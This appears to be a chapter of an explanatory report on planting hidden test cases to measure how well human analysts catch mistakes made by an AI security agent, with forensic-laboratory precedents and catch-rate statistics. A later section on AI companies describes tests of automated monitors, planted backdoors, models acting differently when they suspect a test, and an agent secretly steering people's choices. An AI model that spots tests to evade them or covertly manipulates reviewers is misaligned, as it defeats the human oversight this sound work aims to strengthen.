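The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, hides some of its tests among its routine cases. A quality division separate from the analysts invents a suspect, obtains a real police case number, packs the evidence as the police would and hands it in at the police property room. From 2015 to 2018 it submitted 973 such cases. Analysts reported recognising 51 of them, about 5 percent, and may have recognised a few more. Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards point out that hidden tests cover everything from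 the arrival of the evidence to the final report, and are one of the few methods that can detect misconduct.

### Two kinds of case for a security team

A security team needs to plant two kinds of mistake. In one, the agent takes a wrong action that the analyst should reverse, such as isolating a server that was running a backup. In the other, the agent clears a real threat, such as someone who logs in with a stolen password at a normal hour and slowly copies files that the account's owner never uses.

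Cleared threats are harder to seed because analysts normally see only alerts, and events the agent clears never become alerts. The team first needs a queue of cleared events for analysts to check, such as the daily sample of 20 events that score just below the alarm threshold, described earlier as a way to estimate misses. If nobody checks cleared events, the catch rate for cleared threats is zero and a test is unnecessary.

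The team should report the two catch rates separately because a bias that raises one can lower the other. An analyst who is too quick to see attacks might catch 90 percent of the cleared threats but only 40 percent of the wrongful isolations, and the average of 65 percent would hide the low rate.

As in the audit test of analysts, some cases should show the agent making the right decision. Ghanem recommends matching each faulty case with a similar one that has no fault. For example, a case in which the agent wrongly isolates a machine because of a backup program could be paired with one in which it correctly isolates a machine because ransomware is imitating that program.

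The inspection game in the previous section suggested a rate of about one test in every 96 alerts. An analyst who opens 48 alerts a shift would get about 110 test cases a year. If half are controls, about 55 would contain a mistake to catch.

### How precise is a catch rate?

Suppose an analyst catches 34 of 40 seeded mistakes, or 85 percent. The analyst's long-run rate could be quite different, because 40 cases leave a lot to luck. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of cases, a standard 95 percent interval (the Wilson interval) is

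(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.85 and *n* = 40, the interval runs from about 71 to 93 percent.

A colleague who catches 30 of 40, or 75 percent, has an interval of about 60 to 86 percent. The gap between the two is too small to conclude that the first analyst is better, because two analysts who both catch 80 percent in the long run will differ by four or more cases out of 40 about a third of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 85 and 75 percent, the company would need about 250 seeded mistakes for each analyst, which would take four and a half years at 55 a year.

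Catch rates are therefore of little use for ranking analysts, although they can reveal serious trouble: an analyst who catches only 15 of 40 test cases almost certainly needs help. Catch rates are more useful for a whole team. If five analysts together catch 170 of 200, the interval narrows to about 79 to 89 percent, though it is slightly wider if each analyst's results tend to be alike. That is precise enough to show whether a new alert screen has raised the rate from 70 percent.

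### When seeded cases flatter the reviewer

A reviewer can catch most of the seeded mistakes and still miss most of the mistakes the system makes itself. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares proficiency tests to calibrating an instrument, where failing rules out any claim to accuracy but passing doesn't guarantee accurate measurements in the field.

Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, which earlier compared an agent with the model that checks it, can measure this gap for a human reviewer:

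ρ = miss rate on the system's own errors / miss rate on independently seeded errors

The analyst in the example missed six of 40 seeded mistakes, or 15 percent. Suppose an audit then finds 40 real cases in which the agent was wrong, and the analyst had accepted the agent's decision in 18 of them, or 45 percent. The ratio of the two miss rates is 3. The company would have reported a catch rate of 85 percent, but the analyst caught only 55 percent of the agent's real mistakes. If the agent makes 20 mistakes a month, the company would expect three to get past the analyst based on the seeded cases, when nine do.

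A ratio well above 1 would not be surprising. The person who invents a seeded case usually has a particular clue in mind, and other people tend to notice it. The agent's own mistakes come from misleading evidence, which may also mislead the analyst, especially if the agent's explanation is on the screen. Ghanem predicts that the ratio will be higher when reviewers see the agent's verdict before forming their own, but nobody has tested this directly. A company could test it by hiding the verdict in a random half of the cases.

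The ratio is even less precise than the catch rates used to calculate it. With 40 cases of each type, a ratio of 3 is compatible with a true value from about 1.3 to 6.8. The ratio is also probably too low, because the calculation leaves out mistakes that both the analyst and the auditor missed. Ghanem wants a separate ratio for each type of fault, since a reviewer might tend to miss the same stolen accounts as the agent but not the same ransomware.

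The company can make its seeded cases harder by using the agent's errors. It runs the agent on old incidents for which investigators have established the outcome, then adds the ones the agent gets wrong to the analysts' queue. Mistakes that analysts have already reversed are a worse source, because they are the ones people find easy to catch. A new version of the agent will make different mistakes, so the company has to repeat this after every update.

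### The untested reviewers at AI companies

Companies that build the most advanced AI have begun to test their automated monitors with seeded cases. Apollo Research planted misbehaviour of varying severity in real records of AI agents' work and measured how much the monitors in Anthropic's automatic mode and OpenAI's coding agent missed. But Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo write in their November 2026 report that nobody had run or published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. OpenAI lists reliability standards for those reviewers as future work.

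Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies plant flaws throughout their agents' activity, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. They want a US government task force to make this part of a reporting standard, and cite the airport and laboratory tests as precedents. They also warn that such tests probably overstate how often real flaws are detected, because people and AI models may behave differently when they suspect a test.

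The proposed measure should count a flaw as caught only if a person or an automatic control stops it in time. Suppose a company plants 1,000 flaws, the monitors flag 900, and people find five of the other 100. Together, the monitors and people miss only 95 flaws, or 9.5 percent. But people at Anthropic read only about 50 flagged transcripts a week, and at that rate most of the 900 flags might never reach a person.

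Testing the human reviewers separately would add little work because they read so few transcripts. If Anthropic added two seeded transcripts to the 50 that people read each week, they would have about 4 percent more to read, and Anthropic would have 40 results after 20 weeks. The results would apply only to those reviewers and would not show whether the right transcripts reach them.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest a similar test for decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to start a large training run. The company would have its agents submit some deliberately flawed proposals and count how many the human reviewers reject. One reason for concern is a recent trial in which people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86 percent of the time. Pistillo and colleagues do not say how often people would have chosen that option anyway, so it is hard to judge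 how much the agent influenced them.

### Recognition, workload and trust

If analysts learn to spot seeded cases, the catch rate measures how well they spot tests. Houston's results show that careful preparation can make seeded cases hard to recognize. As in an unannounced exercise, the company can ask analysts whether they suspected a test and score those cases separately. Some will not answer honestly, but a large gap between the catch rates for suspected and unsuspected tests would still be a warning.

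Riz à Porta and colleagues describe another remedy, combining the weapon and bag images in advance so that someone can check each result before using it. This works only where screeners can't see the actual bag. The method suits security analysts well because they rarely see the actual server. They can look the server up, though, so the test case needs a spare machine with a believable history.

At ten minutes each, 110 test cases take an analyst about 18 hours a year, or 1 percent of their time. A team of three analysts that can open only 144 of its 1,010 daily alarms would open one or two fewer of those alarms a day. About one alarm in 100 is a real attack, so the team would leave one more attack unopened roughly every ten weeks. It already leaves eight or nine attacks unopened every day, so it should reduce its false alarms before it worries about seeded cases.

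Staff who discover hidden tests by accident may reasonably feel that the company is spying on them, so it should be as open about these tests as about surprise exercises. The laboratory rules are a sensible model because the regulator may respond to a first unsuccessful performance with training instead of a penalty. The rules also ban laboratories from sending test samples elsewhere, which suggests that some are tempted to do so when a lot depends on the score. If a company ties bonuses to catch rates, its analysts will likewise have a reason to warn each other about the tests.

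Analysts may also start to assume that a striking alert is only a test. If one alert in 96 is a test and about one in 100 is a real attack, that guess could be right nearly half the time. The company can remove the incentive to guess by ending each test as soon as the analyst responds correctly, so that treating the alert as real takes only a few minutes.

### Keeping test cases out of real responses and training data

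A test case can do real harm if it escapes. In 2005, about 4,000 laboratories in 18 countries received live samples of the H2N2 flu virus as part of a proficiency test (Michel, 2005, *April 18, 2005 Intelligence*). The virus is believed to have killed one to four million people in 1957.

Houston's precautions are a better example. Staff volunteers provide the fingerprints for test cases, and the laboratory registers them under false names only in the local database. It presents the cases as burglaries and other non-violent crimes because its analysts do not search state or national databases in such cases. It also checks every unknown DNA profile against an internal list that includes its staff, which keeps the test profiles out of the national DNA database.

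A security team's software can hold a command to reconnect a server during a test, but it can't stop an analyst from phoning a customer or the police. Someone who knows about the test should therefore be on duty whenever a test case is open, and the case should close automatically after a set time. The team also has to leave test cases out of its performance figures. If the agent isolated ten servers in a month, four of them wrongly, counting two planted mistakes as well would raise its apparent error rate from 40 to 50 percent.

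Seeded cases are especially harmful in training data. If the company retrains its agent on analysts' decisions and an analyst has missed a seeded attack, the data will label a real method of attack as harmless, and the agent may learn to ignore it. Even correctly labelled cases, like past exercises, could teach the agent to recognise tests. The company should remove all seeded cases before each retraining, and an auditor can check by searching the training data for a few of them.

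It is safer to track seeded cases as the leader of an unannounced exercise does, with a list of the exact cases, kept on a separate system that neither the analysts nor the agent can read. Putting a hidden mark in each case so that other systems ignore it would be simplest, but an intruder who learned the mark could add it to a real attack. Ghanem also recommends changing the cases regularly and keeping them secret, because an attacker who obtained them could learn which mistakes the company tests for and exploit a different one.
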